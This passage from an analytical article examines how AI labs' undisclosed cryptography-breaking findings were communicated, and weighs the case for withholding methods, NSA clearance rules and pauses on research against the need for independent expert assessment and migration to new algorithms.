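Before Anthropic published the lattice papers, only a small group of reviewers could judge what it had found. Other researchers learned of the result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, reproduces a 29 November post about a different rumour, that someone had found a fast method of factoring. The post's writer predicted "apocalyptic" results if the rumour was true, because anyone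 could then sign web traffic as a certificate authority.

One of three anonymous reviewers told NPR that speculation had created "unnecessary alarm". NPR's report, published just before the release, said the attack would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits (pieces of hardware), whereas CIRG gave that figure for operations (steps in a computation). The attack is hopelessly impractical either way, but readers could not catch the discrepancy until CIRG published its assessment.

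Knodel objects to the commentary that surrounded the testing, but not to the testing itself. She thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and concludes that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". She advises journalists and policymakers to turn to independent cryptographers, standards bodies and established channels for reporting vulnerabilities. She also quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, who wants considerable resources to go into attacking today's assumptions and finding more robust ones.

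Her advice suits the lattice papers well, because the wait was short and ended with proofs that anyone could read. The undisclosed findings have no publication date. Soghoian describes who filled the gap that week:

- Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the matter was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.
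- Bruce Schneier added to his blog that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

Shostack recounts that Prince told people "do not ignore this" and then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines". A hospital manager who read all of this could not have known whether to call in staff over the weekend or put the matter on next month's agenda.

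As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and speaking out could cut them off from the most important event in their field. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, issued only one statement, which named no algorithm and was not linked from its home page. That left NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking publicly for the government.

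Sharing undisclosed findings with experts would make leaks more likely, but the experts could say a good deal without revealing a method. CIRG saw the lattice results two weeks early and had an assessment ready on the day of publication. A similar panel could study the undisclosed findings and announce only which algorithms they affect and how soon owners need to act. A lab could also prove that it has a working attack by recovering the private key in a challenge set by outsiders. People would still have to trust the panel on how much the attack costs to run and how quickly it might improve, the details an administrator with a limited budget most needs.

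### Reasons for withholding the methods

Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. System owners cannot replace a vulnerable algorithm overnight, so publishing a method now would give attackers a head start. The companies also point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which is a reason to migrate quickly.

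The intelligence agencies also worry about theft. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that some officials feared China could steal it and use it to break encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, so the agencies can't be sure the findings are safe there. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

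NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules, according to the sources in The Jerusalem Post. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that the government should decide who sees what, and when.

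Clearance rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and ultimately failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. The main objection, which appears in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), is that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Soghoian also thinks it is unwise to tell AI labs to stop, and doubts that it would work.

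A first look would also give NSA a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, and an undisclosed weakness is useful for breaking them. US agencies handle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for government use. Soghoian believes this process is biased. NSA did issue a public warning this time, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. That counts in its favour, although nobody outside the government knows whether the agency had already found the weaknesses.

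The case for keeping a working method secret is strong while the vulnerable algorithm is still in wide use. The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker, because Google has already announced that Chrome will drop P-256 authority keys and most specialists already suspect the 256-bit curves. The case for stopping the search is the weakest, because although a pause reduces the risk of theft, it also means that defenders learn nothing new about ML-KEM and ML-DSA during the years when everyone is moving to them.

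Limits on commercial models could also hold back independent testing. CIRG's cost estimate and the second attack on HAWK both relied on AI models. If the new safeguards block all requests for such work, outside cryptographers will find it harder to check what the labs tell them. The companies could avoid this by giving vetted researchers fuller access, but their statement of 5 December does not mention this.
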